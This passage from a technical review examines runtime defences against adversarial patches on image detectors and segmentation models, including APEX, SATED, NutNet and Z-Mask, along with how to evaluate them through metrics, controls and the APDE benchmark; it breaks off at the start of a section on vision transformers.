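Patch-Agnostic Defense (PAD), from 2024, looks for regions that are unrelated to their surroundings, as a sticker is to the coat it's stuck on, and that differ from them in image quality. It turns both signals into heatmaps and uses Segment Anything (SAM), a large pretrained model that outlines objects in almost any picture, to give the suspicious area a clean edge. Neither step requires examples of patches.

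Adversarial Patch EXterminator (APEX) develops this approach further. Wang, Ni and colleagues presented it in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They start from the observation that a tiny patch hardly affects statistics taken over a whole image. APEX therefore runs the detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5 or so, because a hiding attack often pushes a person's score below the normal threshold without reducing it to zero. It crops the image around these faint detections and examines each crop:

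1. **Blur heatmap.** Blur the crop, which weakens natural texture more than the bold shapes of a patch, and compare neighbouring windows.
2. **Boundary heatmap.** Look for abrupt changes in the direction and strength of edges, at three scales.
3. **Mask.** Average the two heatmaps, keep the top 15% of values and drop small isolated spots. SAM then divides the crop into segments, and APEX selects those with more than 70% of their area under the remaining spots.
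4. **Repair.** Widen the mask slightly and fill it with LaMa, a pretrained inpainting network.

The comparison in the blur heatmap uses mutual information:

$$MI(P,Q)=\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

The mutual information between two neighbouring windows, P and Q, is calculated from p(u, v), the share of matching positions at which P has grey level u and Q has grey level v. Its true value is zero if the levels in P reveal nothing about those in Q. Wang and colleagues argue that a patch lowers mutual information because it is unrelated to its surroundings. PatchBlock, the defence for low-power hardware, looks for abnormally high values instead.

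The disagreement may come from how the quantity is estimated. In a small window with varied pixels, almost every pair of grey levels occurs only once, so the formula gives a high value even for unrelated windows. APEX's printed heatmap formula also gives higher scores to higher mutual information, which is the opposite of its stated reasoning. The heatmap may therefore partly measure rich texture, which would make APEX more similar to Jedi than its description suggests. In the paper's own tests on noise-like patches, removing the blur heatmap lowered mAP from 88.5 to 71.4. Removing the boundary heatmap raised the false-positive rate from 5.6% to 24.0%.

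In those tests, APEX raised YOLOv3's mAP from 38.5 to 90.2 on noise-like patches called AdvPatch and from 15.7 to 76.8 on a set of naturalistic ones. PAD reached 88.2 and 60.2 on the same two sets. PAD or SAC slightly outscored APEX in several combinations of detector and attack. APEX's mask overlapped the true patch by more than half for 82% of the AdvPatch patches and 62% of the naturalistic ones.

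The physical results are less informative. Wang and colleagues filmed people with a printed AdvPatch 28 cm square, and from one metre away it succeeded against undefended YOLOv3 only 29.7% of the time. APEX reduced this to 3.7%, but Jedi, a much simpler method, reduced it to 4.7%. APEX also failed in very dark scenes and when the patch was similar in shape to the object. It took between 6.9 and 9.2 seconds per image on an A6000 graphics card. Processing different images in parallel on eight cards reduced the average to 1.2 seconds, which helps with a large archive but doesn't shorten the delay for a car.

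Semantic-Aware Training-free Explainable Defense (SATED), by Jing and colleagues, replaces the heatmaps with a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures and text. The prompt describes patches as limited in area, intended to disrupt a vision model, and different in content and style from the rest of the scene. The model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, scans the picture for candidates. It is prompted to check whether each candidate's content is related to its surroundings and to reassess any that are. It then outputs boxes and points that mark the patches, an explanation, and an instruction for the repair. SAM 2 turns the boxes and points into a mask, and an image generator, FLUX.1-fill, replaces the marked pixels.

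In the SATED paper's own tests with YOLOv8n, SATED raised mAP on the P1 patches from 68.5 to 90.6, while PAD reached only 70.7. SATED found 85% of the flower patches, about the same as NutNet, but only 1.4% of the pixels in its masks were wrong, compared with 64% for NutNet. Part of this precision comes from the question about context, without which the share of wrong pixels rose from 1.2% to 3.3% on one type of patch and from 2.5% to 6.7% on another.

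SATED's assumption about meaning can also be wrong. Harmless advertisements on buses, stickers on laptops and cartoons on T-shirts often have nothing to do with their surroundings. An attacker could also choose a design that suits its place, such as a floral print on a dress. SATED runs three large models one after another, so it is better suited to checking stored images than live video.

The two 2026 papers also report very different results for the older defences. Both tested them on YOLOv8 against what appears to be the same attack, a patch that lowers the detector's confidence that it has found an object. LGS raised mAP from 39.1 to 67.8 in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but lowered it from 56.7 to 47.5 in those by Jing and colleagues. Jedi raised mAP by 33 points in one paper and 2 in the other. Differences in images, patch sizes and settings could explain this, so a new method's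 lead over its rivals may depend heavily on how its developers set up the comparison.

### Filling, damping or inpainting

Once a defence has a mask, the simplest repair is to fill the area with one colour. Z-Mask, SAC and PAD use black, NutNet uses grey, and PatchZero uses the average colour of the dataset. A uniform area contains no texture for the model to respond to, but its outline adds an artificial edge to the image.

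LGS and MaskNet can dim pixels partially. This limits the damage when the mask is wrong, because a hedge mistaken for a patch loses some contrast but stays visible. However, a real patch may also keep enough of its pattern to work, as happened with LGS in the tests by Rossolini and colleagues. In a later comparison, Zheng and colleagues considered damping too weak for smooth patches, so they used LGS only to locate the patch and then filled the area as they did for the other defences. This change probably helps to explain why LGS beat Z-Mask in their comparison but not in the earlier study.

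Inpainting tries to make the area look natural. Jedi works from the boundary inwards, replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of nearby pixels outside the mask. LaMa and image generators draw on what they have learned from other pictures. Jing and colleagues kept SATED's masks and changed only the repair, which gave the following mAP scores:

| Patch | Black | Navier-Stokes | Generated content |
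|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OBJ | 89.9 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| P1 | 83.8 | 79.6 | 90.6 |
| P2 | 79.3 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| P3 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 91.8 |
| T-SEA | 77.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 |

The Navier-Stokes method uses equations from fluid dynamics to extend the surrounding colours and edges into the gap. It did worse than filling the gap with black on three of the five patches. Filling it with generated content always worked best, but the advantage over black ranged from 1.5 to 13.3 points.

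Zheng and colleagues tried three repairs with nine defences and reached a different conclusion. The choice of repair mattered much less than the choice of defence. Black was slightly better than grey, and inpainting helped some defences but not others. The two results are compatible if good inpainting helps mainly when the mask is accurate, since inpainting half of a patch won't help much while the other half is still visible. Accuracy matters particularly at the border. Xu and colleagues found that even the 1% of patch pixels their finder missed could affect the result, and mAP fell by 1 to 2 points when Wang and colleagues didn't widen the mask before inpainting.

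No repair can bring back what the patch covered. Suppose two scenes, x₁ and x₂, are identical except for an area that the same patch then hides completely. The camera records the same image in both cases, so any defence D has to produce the same result:

$$\tilde x_1=\tilde x_2\;\Rightarrow\;D(\tilde x_1)=D(\tilde x_2)$$

If the patch covers the first digit of a speed limit, the sign might read 30 or 80, and an inpainting network can only fill in whichever digit looks more likely. It does much better with a patch on a plain coat, because the visible part of the coat shows what the rest probably looks like. But the model could have recognised the person without the missing pixels, so the benefit of inpainting here is that it removes an artificial hole that could interfere with recognition.

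Xu and colleagues gave PatchZero's repair step perfect masks and measured how much performance was still lost. The first two rows show accuracy and the third shows average precision, all in per cent.

| Images and patch size | Clean | Patch, no defence | Perfect mask, mean fill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, 2% of image | 81.6 | 14.4 | 81.4 |
| RESISC-45 (aerial views), 9% of image | 92.9 | 3.0 | 87.8 |
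| PASCAL VOC, 120 × 120 pixels | 49.2 | 6.5 | 43.0 |

A mean fill lost almost nothing with small patches, but with larger ones it could not recover 5 to 6 points, however well the defence located the patch. Inpainting might recover some of that loss, but only the part caused by the fill's unnatural appearance.

Filling the masked region with generated content can produce a plausible but false scene, a risk that a black rectangle doesn't carry. Wang and colleagues chose LaMa over more powerful generators partly because those may invent objects or details. A generator could also extend an empty pavement over the spot where a child was standing, and the vision model would then classify the path as clear with high confidence. A safer design would output the mask with the repaired image, so that a car's planning software could treat the area as unknown and slow down.

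## How should a runtime defence be evaluated?

Published tests sometimes give conflicting results even on whether a defence helps, as they did for LGS in the papers on APEX and SATED. To judge such results, a reader needs to know what the testers measured, which images they used and what they compared the defence with.

### Scores for the protected model

The most direct way to evaluate a runtime defence is to measure how well the protected model performs on attacked images. For object detectors, testers usually report average precision (AP). To calculate it, they sort the detector's boxes by confidence and work down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

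A predicted box counts as a match if it overlaps the object enough, but papers set different thresholds. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) trained a network to find printed patches and scored the same output in two ways. Its AP was 0.943 at an overlap threshold of 0.5, but 0.686 when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Rossolini and colleagues evaluated Z-Mask with the stricter COCO measure, averaged over many kinds of object, while Zheng and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 and scored only people. Faster R-CNN therefore has a clean score of 0.357 in the Z-Mask study and 96.92 out of 100 in Zheng's, and comparing the two would be meaningless.

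AP also depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. Suppose a patch lowers the confidence of every person from 0.9 to 0.4 and the detector reports nothing else. AP stays perfect, but software that discards boxes below 0.5 misses every person.

The attack success rate (ASR) avoids this problem because testers calculate it at a fixed threshold, but they must also decide what counts as success. Braunegg and colleagues, who used appearing attacks, counted a success if the detector reported a box with a confidence above 0.30 that overlapped the patch by at least 0.10 and was at most twice the patch's size. When they pasted patches made for Faster R-CNN into COCO images, 89% caused some false detection, but only 50% produced the object the attacker had chosen.

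For hiding attacks, the ASR may also include people whom the detector would have missed anyway. If the detector misses 5% of people when no patch is present, an ASR of 5% could mean that the defence worked perfectly.

In segmentation, mIoU averages the overlap scores of all classes with equal weight, which can make a serious failure look minor. Cityscapes has 19 scored classes. If a model's overlap score for pedestrians fell from 0.8 to 0 and the others stayed the same, its mIoU would fall by only 0.8/19, or about 0.04. A paper on driving should therefore report separate scores for the classes that matter most.

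### False alarms and clean images

Clean performance is the same task score on images without a patch. It shows whether a defence harms the model's output in normal use, but only for the objects that the testers score. In tests by Jing and colleagues, NutNet raised YOLOv8n's mAP on clean images from 96.4 to 96.8, but it produced false positives on 287 of INRIA's 288 test photographs (99.65%) with flower patches. Some defences erased people's faces without affecting whether the detector found the people.

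Testers usually evaluate a defence's alarm with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images flagged at each threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The area under the curve (AUC) combines results from all thresholds, so it doesn't give the false-alarm rate at the one threshold a deployed system uses.

Video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames an hour, so a defence that flags 1% of clean frames raises 1,080 false alarms an hour. These may come in clusters, since a harmless poster that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more while it stays in view.

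Small test sets can't rule out such rates. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean frames is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect result on 1,000 clean images is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 324 false alarms an hour. Showing that the rate is below one an hour would take about 324,000 clean frames without an alarm, or three hours of video. In practice it would take much more, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and therefore not independent.

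The share of attacked images in a test set affects what fraction of a defence's alarms are correct, but it doesn't change the ROC curve. Suppose a defence flags 96% of attacked images and 4% of clean ones. If half the images contain a patch, 96% of its alarms are correct. Braunegg and colleagues suggest adding enough clean COCO images to make attacked ones about 2.5% of the total. In 1,000 such images, the defence would flag 24 of the 25 attacked ones and 39 of the 975 clean ones, so only 38% of its alarms would be correct.

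### Mask accuracy and running time

To calculate mask IoU, let TP be the number of patch pixels that the mask covers, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other pixels it covers by mistake. Zheng and colleagues calculate the score over N images in two ways:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n (TP_n+FP_n+FN_n)},\qquad
\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\frac{TP_n}{TP_n+FP_n+FN_n}$$

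A paper that reports only a mask IoU pooled across images can make a defence that misses most small patches look good. Suppose one image has 10,000 patch pixels and a mask IoU of 0.9, and another has 1,000 patch pixels and a mask IoU of 0.1. With no false positives, the masks cover 9,000 and 100 patch pixels. The pooled IoU is then 9,100/11,000 = 0.83, but the average over the two images is 0.50.

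False positives can pull the pooled score below the average over images, because a few masks that spill over large areas add heavily to the pooled denominator. Zheng and colleagues propose comparing the two scores to see whether a defence tends to mistake the background for a patch, but their own results cast doubt on this test. NutNet's pooled score was higher than its average over images, which should mean that it rarely makes this mistake, yet they also describe it as prone to marking the background. Counting false-positive pixels directly is safer.

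The reference mask can also be wrong. Half of the patches in APRICOT are circles, but the original labels are rectangles. A circle fills only 79% of the square around it, so a perfect mask of a circular patch seen head-on would get a mask IoU of 0.79. *Segment and Complete* (2021) fixed this by adding hand-drawn pixel masks, called APRICOT-Mask. Mask IoU also requires a yes-or-no decision for each pixel. LGS dims pixels by varying amounts, so Rossolini and colleagues reported no mask IoU for it when they tested ACAT.

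Running times depend on the hardware, the image size and the code. LGS was faster than Z-Mask on attacked frames in the ACAT tests, but took about twice as long as Z-Mask in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. A useful timing test measures clean and attacked frames separately and makes clear whether the figures include the vision model's own running time.

### Photographed patches and simulated streets

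APRICOT is still a common test for defences against printed patches. Braunegg and colleagues made one circular and one square patch for each combination of ten object types and three detectors, 60 in all, and printed them about 25 centimetres wide. Twenty volunteers photographed them with their phones in public places in summer 2019, from various distances and angles. A patch typically fills about 2% of the picture, and it is bent in about a quarter of the photographs. Six patches form a development set of 138 photographs, and the other 54 form a test set of 873. Different volunteers also took the photographs in each set, so developers can tune a defence on one set without seeing the patches or scenes in the other.

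The patches were much weaker in photographs than in digital tests. On average across all patches, the rate at which they made Faster R-CNN report some false object fell from 77% to 38%, and the rate at which they produced the intended object fell from 24% to 11%. Part of the drop comes from patch size, because the digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the image.

APRICOT's patches are real prints, so it tests how well a defence finds them under natural conditions. It can't test whether a detector finds the right objects after the defence has run, because Braunegg and colleagues labelled only the patches in the scenes. It is also limited to object detectors.

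Simulation offers more control. *CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool, built on the CARLA driving simulator, that puts a patch on a roadside billboard or the back of a truck. The tool then places the camera car and other road users at random positions nearby and saves an image with the correct labels. The datasets cover segmentation, 2D and 3D object detection, and depth estimation from a single camera.

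The tool can leave the billboard blank to produce a clean version of the same scene. It also records the positions of the billboard and the camera, so testers can work out exactly which pixels belong to the patch. Neither is possible with APRICOT's photographs alone. The test is demanding because the patches are optimised for a particular model and billboard. But the patches are never printed or photographed with a real camera, and a simulated street can't include every effect of weather, wear and lighting.

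### Three controls

The simplest control is to run the undefended model on the same attacked images. Without it, a defence can look strong only because the attack was weak. Jing and colleagues report that SATED reduced the attack success rate on APRICOT to 2.25%, but the rate without a defence was only 7.97%. A version of SAC trained for the test reached 2.17%. Even if all 1,011 photographs were used, the two defences would differ by less than one photograph, which is too little to rank them.

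A random patch of the same size shows how much harm comes from covering part of the scene. With S for the model's score, the share of the remaining harm that the defence repairs is

$$r=\frac{S_{\text{defended}}-S_{\text{attacked}}}{S_{\text{random}}-S_{\text{attacked}}}$$

Z-Mask's 93% on BiseNet in the earlier comparison was obtained this way. The ratio becomes meaningless when the attack does little more harm than the random pattern, because the denominator is then close to zero.

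Random patches are also a useful check on methods that learn to find attacks. Braunegg and colleagues trained one patch detector on adversarial patches and another on random noise patches, and trained both to detect ordinary objects as well. On APRICOT, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, they reached APs of 0.943 and 0.936 respectively. The noise-trained detector could not have learned anything specific to attacks, so colour, shape and texture were enough to find nearly all the patches. An attacker could remove those clues by making a patch look more ordinary.

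The third control is a perfect mask, which separates mistakes in finding the patch from everything that happens afterwards. Rossolini and colleagues used a version of this idea when they tested ACAT on nine CARLA-GeAR scenes with 50 images each. They started ACAT from either Z-Mask's mask or a perfect one. The table gives mIoU in per cent for two of the scenes:

| Condition | BiseNet, scene 8 | DDRNet, scene 7 |
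|---|---:|---:|
| No patch | 24.46 | 30.73 |
| Patch, no defence | 21.53 | 18.04 |
| Patch, Z-Mask | 21.46 | 27.15 |
| Patch, ACAT started by Z-Mask | 18.54 | 26.48 |
| Patch, ACAT started by a perfect mask | 23.83 | 29.21 |

In scene 8, ACAT made BiseNet's predictions worse than no defence when Z-Mask supplied the starting mask, but it recovered most of the lost performance when given a perfect mask. The problem was therefore Z-Mask's starting mask, not ACAT's tracking, which would have been easy to blame without the perfect-mask control.

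Some attacks in the other scenes are weak. In scene 1, the patch raised DDRNet's mIoU by 0.65 points, so a defence had no damage to repair. With 50 images per scene, differences of about a point may be noise. The comparison also lacks a control with a random pattern on the same billboards, which would show whether any busy poster has a similar effect.

### The APDE benchmark

At the ICCV conference in 2025, Zheng and colleagues presented a test that compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Its images form the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset.

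The dataset uses 1,000 photographs with people from INRIA and COCO, resized or padded to 416 × 416 pixels. For hiding attacks, a patch is pasted onto every labelled person. For appearing attacks, patches 30 to 80 pixels long are placed at random in images without people. A higher AP on "person" then means a more successful attack, so a better defence gives a lower AP. With 94 types of patch, the dataset contains 94,000 images, 60% for training and 40% for testing.

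The attacker knows the detector but, in the main test, does not account for the defence. Eight of the 13 attacks cover all 11 detectors and account for 88 of the 94 patch types. Three of those eight are versions of one method, T-SEA, and two more are versions of another, so the collection is less varied than one might expect from 94 patch types.

Zheng and colleagues tested the nine defences without formal guarantees against hiding attacks on all 11 detectors. They tested the two certified defences separately because those need limits on the number and size of patches. The table gives average precision (AP) for detecting people, out of 100, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. "Lowest" is the lowest AP for any combination of detector and attack.

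| Defence | Average under attack | Lowest under attack | Clean images | Time per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 32.1 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 459 ms |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 832 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 62 ms |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 44 ms |
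| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12.2 s |

Every defence helped a lot on average, but even the best left AP about 16 points below the clean level. The top three are less than a point apart, which is too small a gap to rank them given how much results vary with the choice of attacks. They differ more in their minimums and speed. NutNet has by far the highest minimum and is more than 400 times as fast as PAD. Z-Mask's very low minimum comes from a transformer-based detector, a kind of model it wasn't designed for. None of the nine could process 30 frames a second on the test hardware, since even SAC, the fastest, takes 44 milliseconds per frame and a new frame arrives every 33.

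NutNet's lead under attack should be weighed against its losses on clean images. It lowers AP by 3.3 points on clean images and raises it by 45.8 on attacked ones. If AP could be averaged over frames, which is only roughly true, NutNet would improve the total only when more than 6.7% of frames contained an attack. The break-even point is about 13% for LGS and below 0.1% for NAPGuard. This calculation treats every missed person as equally harmful. An attacker who hides someone at a chosen moment may do far more damage than scattered misses, so a developer could reasonably accept some loss on clean frames. But for a camera that is rarely attacked, NAPGuard's negligible loss on clean images may matter more than NutNet's extra half a point under attack.

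A better way to handle this trade-off is to compare defences at the same rate of lost predictions. *Saliuitl* does this, measuring how many attacked images each defence recovers at that rate. Papers that test each defence at its own default threshold often compare a cautious setting of one defence with an aggressive setting of another.

### Does a better patch finder make a better defence?

NAPGuard located the patches much more accurately than any other defence in the benchmark, but attacks had the lowest ASR against NutNet, whose mask accuracy was only average. Against AdvPatch, NAPGuard's pooled mask IoU was 65% and NutNet's was 21%, yet AP on people was only about two points higher with NAPGuard (74.4 compared with 72.3). Zheng and colleagues also found that the defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the detectors less well against them.

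A rough mask can be enough if it covers the parts of the patch that disrupt detection. It can also cover some of a wall or a tree without lowering the score, because the benchmark only scores the detection of people. A precise mask may still leave a person too hidden to detect. Zheng and colleagues conclude that average precision (AP) on the attacked objects is a better guide to a defence's performance than mask accuracy. This conclusion is sensible, but it is partly true by construction, because their other measure of performance, the attack success rate (ASR), is calculated from the same detector output.

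Jing and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson in their 2026 paper on SATED. A repaired image may have other uses besides finding pedestrians, and erasing faces and shop windows makes it less useful even if AP stays high. They therefore score the masks directly, with six measures:

- The false-positive pixel ratio is the share of masked pixels that don't belong to a patch.
- The false-positive image ratio is the share of images in which wrongly masked pixels exceed 10% of the correctly masked ones.
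- Patch recall is the share of patches at least half covered by the mask.
- Recalled mIoA is the average share of each of those patches that the mask covers.
- Mask IoU, averaged over images, penalises both missed pixels and false positives.
- Mean precision is the average share of each mask that lies on a patch.

Any of these metrics can be misleading on its own. Jedi had false positives on only 2% of images with the P1 patch, but its patch recall was 0.27%, so it was hardly masking anything. On Cityscapes, every defence found all the patches, but mask IoU ranged from 25% for Jedi to 98% for SATED.

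The Cityscapes results also help to reconcile the two papers. In segmentation, every pixel outside the patch can count towards the score, so masking clean pixels by mistake can lower it. With a patch of 150 × 300 pixels, BiseNet's mIoU fell from 55.4 without a defence to 52.3 with NutNet and 51.7 with Jedi. SATED, with almost no false positives, raised it to 62.0. How much mask accuracy matters therefore depends on how much of the image the system uses. AP on people may be enough for an alarm that counts people, but a car that also needs the road, the kerb and the signs should be evaluated with both kinds of measurement.

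Jing and colleagues designed both the measures and SATED, the defence that does best on them. SATED's low false-positive rates are convincing because the definitions are simple and the gaps between defences are large, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### A checklist for published claims

1. How did the undefended model score on the same attacked images, and did the attack do more harm than a random pattern of the same size?
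2. Do the compared scores use the same classes, overlap limit and confidence threshold?
3. What was the worst result, and how many truly different attacks did the testers try?
4. How many clean frames did the testers use, and how many false alarms an hour would the defence raise at the threshold they chose?
5. Is the mask IoU pooled over pixels or averaged over images, and do the authors report false positives separately?
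6. How much performance would a perfect mask recover?
7. Did the testers measure the running time on hardware like the intended system's, and how long did the slowest frames take?
8. Who set up the competing defences, and did they get as much tuning as the new one?
9. Did the testers keep the patches and scenes they used for tuning out of the final test?
10. Did they film printed patches, and did the attacker know about the defence?

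## Do the defences work equally well across tasks and architectures?

The APDE averages combine 11 detectors, and a defence that works well on one detector can do little for another. The table gives the scores that Zheng and colleagues measured for three defences, averaged over the hiding attacks. Scores are average precision (AP) for detecting people, out of 100. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the share of the lost AP that Z-Mask and NutNet recovered.

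| Detector | Clean | Attacked, no defence | Z-Mask | LGS | NutNet | Z-Mask recovered | NutNet recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv2 | 82.19 | 21.73 | 49.46 | 63.04 | 68.68 | 46% | 78% |
| YOLOv3 | 96.87 | 28.40 | 77.26 | 85.12 | 85.42 | 71% | 83% |
| YOLOv4 | 94.36 | 39.97 | 61.73 | 73.78 | 82.80 | 40% | 79% |
| YOLOv5 | 94.90 | 46.03 | 62.72 | 72.45 | 80.92 | 34% | 71% |
| YOLOv7 | 95.58 | 65.14 | 69.26 | 72.71 | 63.66 | 14% | −5% |
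| SSD | 81.28 | 16.59 | 56.65 | 64.91 | 69.20 | 62% | 81% |
| CenterNet | 92.10 | 14.66 | 45.53 | 61.85 | 71.04 | 40% | 73% |
| RetinaNet | 96.03 | 25.84 | 51.00 | 75.78 | 82.75 | 36% | 81% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.20 | 28.89 | 57.23 | 78.68 | 86.80 | 41% | 85% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.92 | 46.37 | 62.25 | 80.55 | 83.95 | 31% | 74% |
| Deformable DETR | 92.23 | 4.56 | 30.73 | 58.52 | 66.56 | 30% | 71% |

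Z-Mask scored 77.26 on YOLOv3 but only 30.73 on Deformable DETR, the only transformer-based detector here. It scored 6.43 against the worst attack on Deformable DETR, while NutNet never fell below 55.79.

The recovered shares don't support the conclusion that over-activation defences fail on transformers. The attacks left the undefended Deformable DETR with an AP of 4.56, so Z-Mask had far more AP to recover. It recovered 30% of the lost AP, about the same share as on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, which are convolutional, though it recovered well over half on YOLOv3 and SSD. Deformable DETR's transformer also normally takes its input from a convolutional network, so Z-Mask may have been using activations from ordinary convolutional layers.

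On YOLOv7, NutNet did slightly worse than no defence at all, and DIFFender did worse still, with 56.53. YOLOv7 withstood the attacks better than any other detector, so a defence had less lost performance to recover. NutNet also did more harm to YOLOv7. On clean images, Zheng and colleagues found that it lowered YOLOv7's score by 8.4 points but Mask R-CNN's by only 1.1. NutNet examines the image without using the detector, so with the same settings it should put the same grey blocks on a clean photograph whichever detector follows. The difference is therefore probably due to how much the blocks disrupt each detector.

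A defence can weaken an attack on one detector and strengthen the same attack on another. For appearing attacks, a higher AP on "person" means the attack works better. With patches made on YOLOv2, Z-Mask reduced this score from 35.43 to 6.5 on YOLOv2 but raised it from 2.99 to 12.01 on SSD. DIFFender also raised the SSD score, to 12.58. Zheng and colleagues write that only Ad-YOLO made results worse in this test, but their own SSD figures contradict this.

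### Why LGS beat Z-Mask on detectors

LGS had a higher average than Z-Mask on all 11 detectors, although Z-Mask had led in most of the tests on attacked images in the paper that introduced it. This is probably partly because Zheng and colleagues strengthened LGS by filling the areas it found instead of dimming them. The benchmark also differs from the earlier tests in several other ways.

Zheng and colleagues put a patch on every person, so one image can contain many patches, but the number of patches doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between LGS and Z-Mask. In a separate test with an attack called T-SEA, they varied the number from one to three. On Faster R-CNN, LGS led Z-Mask by 5.0 points with one patch (74.23 to 69.25) and by 5.1 with three. On YOLOv3, the two were never more than 1.4 points apart. The gaps in the main test were much larger, at 18 points on Faster R-CNN and 8 on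 YOLOv3.

The choice of attacks matters more. In the supplement's test of patch shapes, Z-Mask beat LGS on square T-SEA patches (73.35 to 67.3), on the rectangular AdvCloak patch (42.07 to 30.56) and on a round sticker (70.52 to 56.27). LGS was slightly ahead on dog-shaped and cartoon patches. Its overall lead therefore depends on which attacks are averaged.

Patch position and size may also have hurt Z-Mask's performance, though this is conjecture. A mask that spills over the edge of a patch on someone's chest also covers part of the person, whereas the same error around a patch on a wall may do no harm. Z-Mask's pooling windows may also have been too large. With the original detector settings, the smaller deep window would cover about 33 × 42 pixels of a 416 × 416 image. A 20-pixel-wide patch on a person in the background would fill less than a third of that window, so the rest of the window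 would dilute the patch's signal.

In their supplement, Zheng and colleagues only partly explain how they fitted Z-Mask. They started from its published code and initialised it on the INRIA and COCO test sets. The benchmark's images came from the same test sets, which should help Z-Mask, if anything. But the original settings covered only three detectors, and Zheng and colleagues do not report which layers they used for the others. A bad choice could hurt performance. ACAT's mask IoU on DDRNet, for example, fell from 86% to about 50% in a deeper layer. Poor layer choices would explain both Z-Mask's low average and its uneven results, but confirming this would require testing several layers on the same detector.

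### Segmentation in simulated streets

On segmentation models, the ranking of the two defences changes again. Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask, ACAT and LGS on nine scenes from CARLA-GeAR, a driving-simulator tool that places adversarial billboards beside the road. The table shows each model's change in mIoU points relative to the same scene without the billboard. ACAT took its starting masks from Z-Mask. It did not update its channel weights from frame to frame because the scenes consist of separate images.

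| Scene | BiseNet, no defence | BiseNet, Z-Mask | BiseNet, ACAT | BiseNet, LGS | DDRNet, no defence | DDRNet, Z-Mask | DDRNet, ACAT | DDRNet, LGS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −10.2 | −5.32 | −2.9 | −8.63 | +0.65 | −2.27 | +0.59 | +0.45 |
| 2 | −4.32 | −2.35 | −3.4 | −5.09 | −1.74 | −3.2 | −1.73 | −3.51 |
| 3 | −2.81 | −2.81 | −3.15 | −4.09 | −0.6 | −1.32 | −0.67 | +1.01 |
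| 4 | −6.4 | −3.01 | −2.82 | −6.43 | −6.53 | −5.2 | −3.52 | −8.30 |
| 5 | −5.06 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −4.04 | −1.01 | −0.97 | +0.35 | −0.87 |
| 6 | −9.5 | −5.87 | −5.33 | −6.65 | −2.31 | −5.55 | −2.85 | −4.06 |
| 7 | −7.00 | −4.84 | −2.89 | −6.01 | −12.69 | −3.58 | −4.25 | −11.97 |
| 8 | −2.93 | −3.0 | −5.92 | −1.60 | −3.03 | −0.98 | −2.22 | −1.22 |
| 9 | −6.75 | −5.89 | −5.12 | −5.83 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.01 | −1.25 |
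| Average | −6.11 | −3.87 | −3.63 | −5.37 | −3.15 | −2.68 | −1.70 | −3.30 |

On BiseNet, Z-Mask reduced the average loss by a little over a third. On DDRNet, its benefit came almost entirely from scene 7, where it cut the loss from 12.69 points to 3.58. It made DDRNet worse in scenes 1, 2, 3 and 6, raising the loss in scene 6 from 2.31 points to 5.55. Without scene 7, DDRNet's average loss would be 1.96 points with no defence and 2.56 with Z-Mask. LGS made almost no difference to DDRNet on average.

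The CARLA-GeAR results are much weaker than those on digitally pasted patches, where Z-Mask recovered 93% of BiseNet's lost mIoU and 69% of DDRNet's. The comparison is rough because the CARLA-GeAR test has no random-pattern control, but a billboard seen at an angle is probably still harder to defend against than a flat patch pasted onto the image.

ACAT had the best average on both models, but Z-Mask can give it a bad starting mask, as happened on BiseNet in scene 8. ACAT's reset rule didn't help, because a large mask in the wrong place doesn't trigger a reset, and ACAT took only one mask from Z-Mask in that scene. In scene 7 on DDRNet, it needed 33 masks from Z-Mask for 50 images, compared with one when Rossolini and colleagues gave it a perfect mask. With perfect starting masks, its average loss was 1.96 points on BiseNet and 0.73 on DDRNet, so about half of ACAT's average loss in the table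 comes from Z-Mask locating the billboard poorly.

### Classification and depth estimation

Most of the evidence on activation-based defences for image classifiers comes from convolutional networks, and the results vary between those networks. When Yu and colleagues tested feature norm clipping, the defended ResNet-50's accuracy on patched images was 78% of its original accuracy on clean images, compared with 68% for MobileNet-V2.

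Depth estimation is harder to judge. Rossolini and colleagues expect over-activation defences to work on any task where unusually strong activations accompany the damage, but they tested ACAT only on segmentation. The theoretical arguments for over-activation rely on comparing the weights of the attacker's class with those of the correct class, so they don't carry over directly to depth networks, which have no classes and output a distance for each pixel. An attacker who wants a wall to appear 20% farther away may need a much smaller change in the features than one who wants a road labelled as sky. Researchers could repeat the billboard comparison with CARLA-GeAR's depth-estimation datasets.

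### What changes in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and turns each tile into a vector called a token. In each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. For one attention unit, the calculation is

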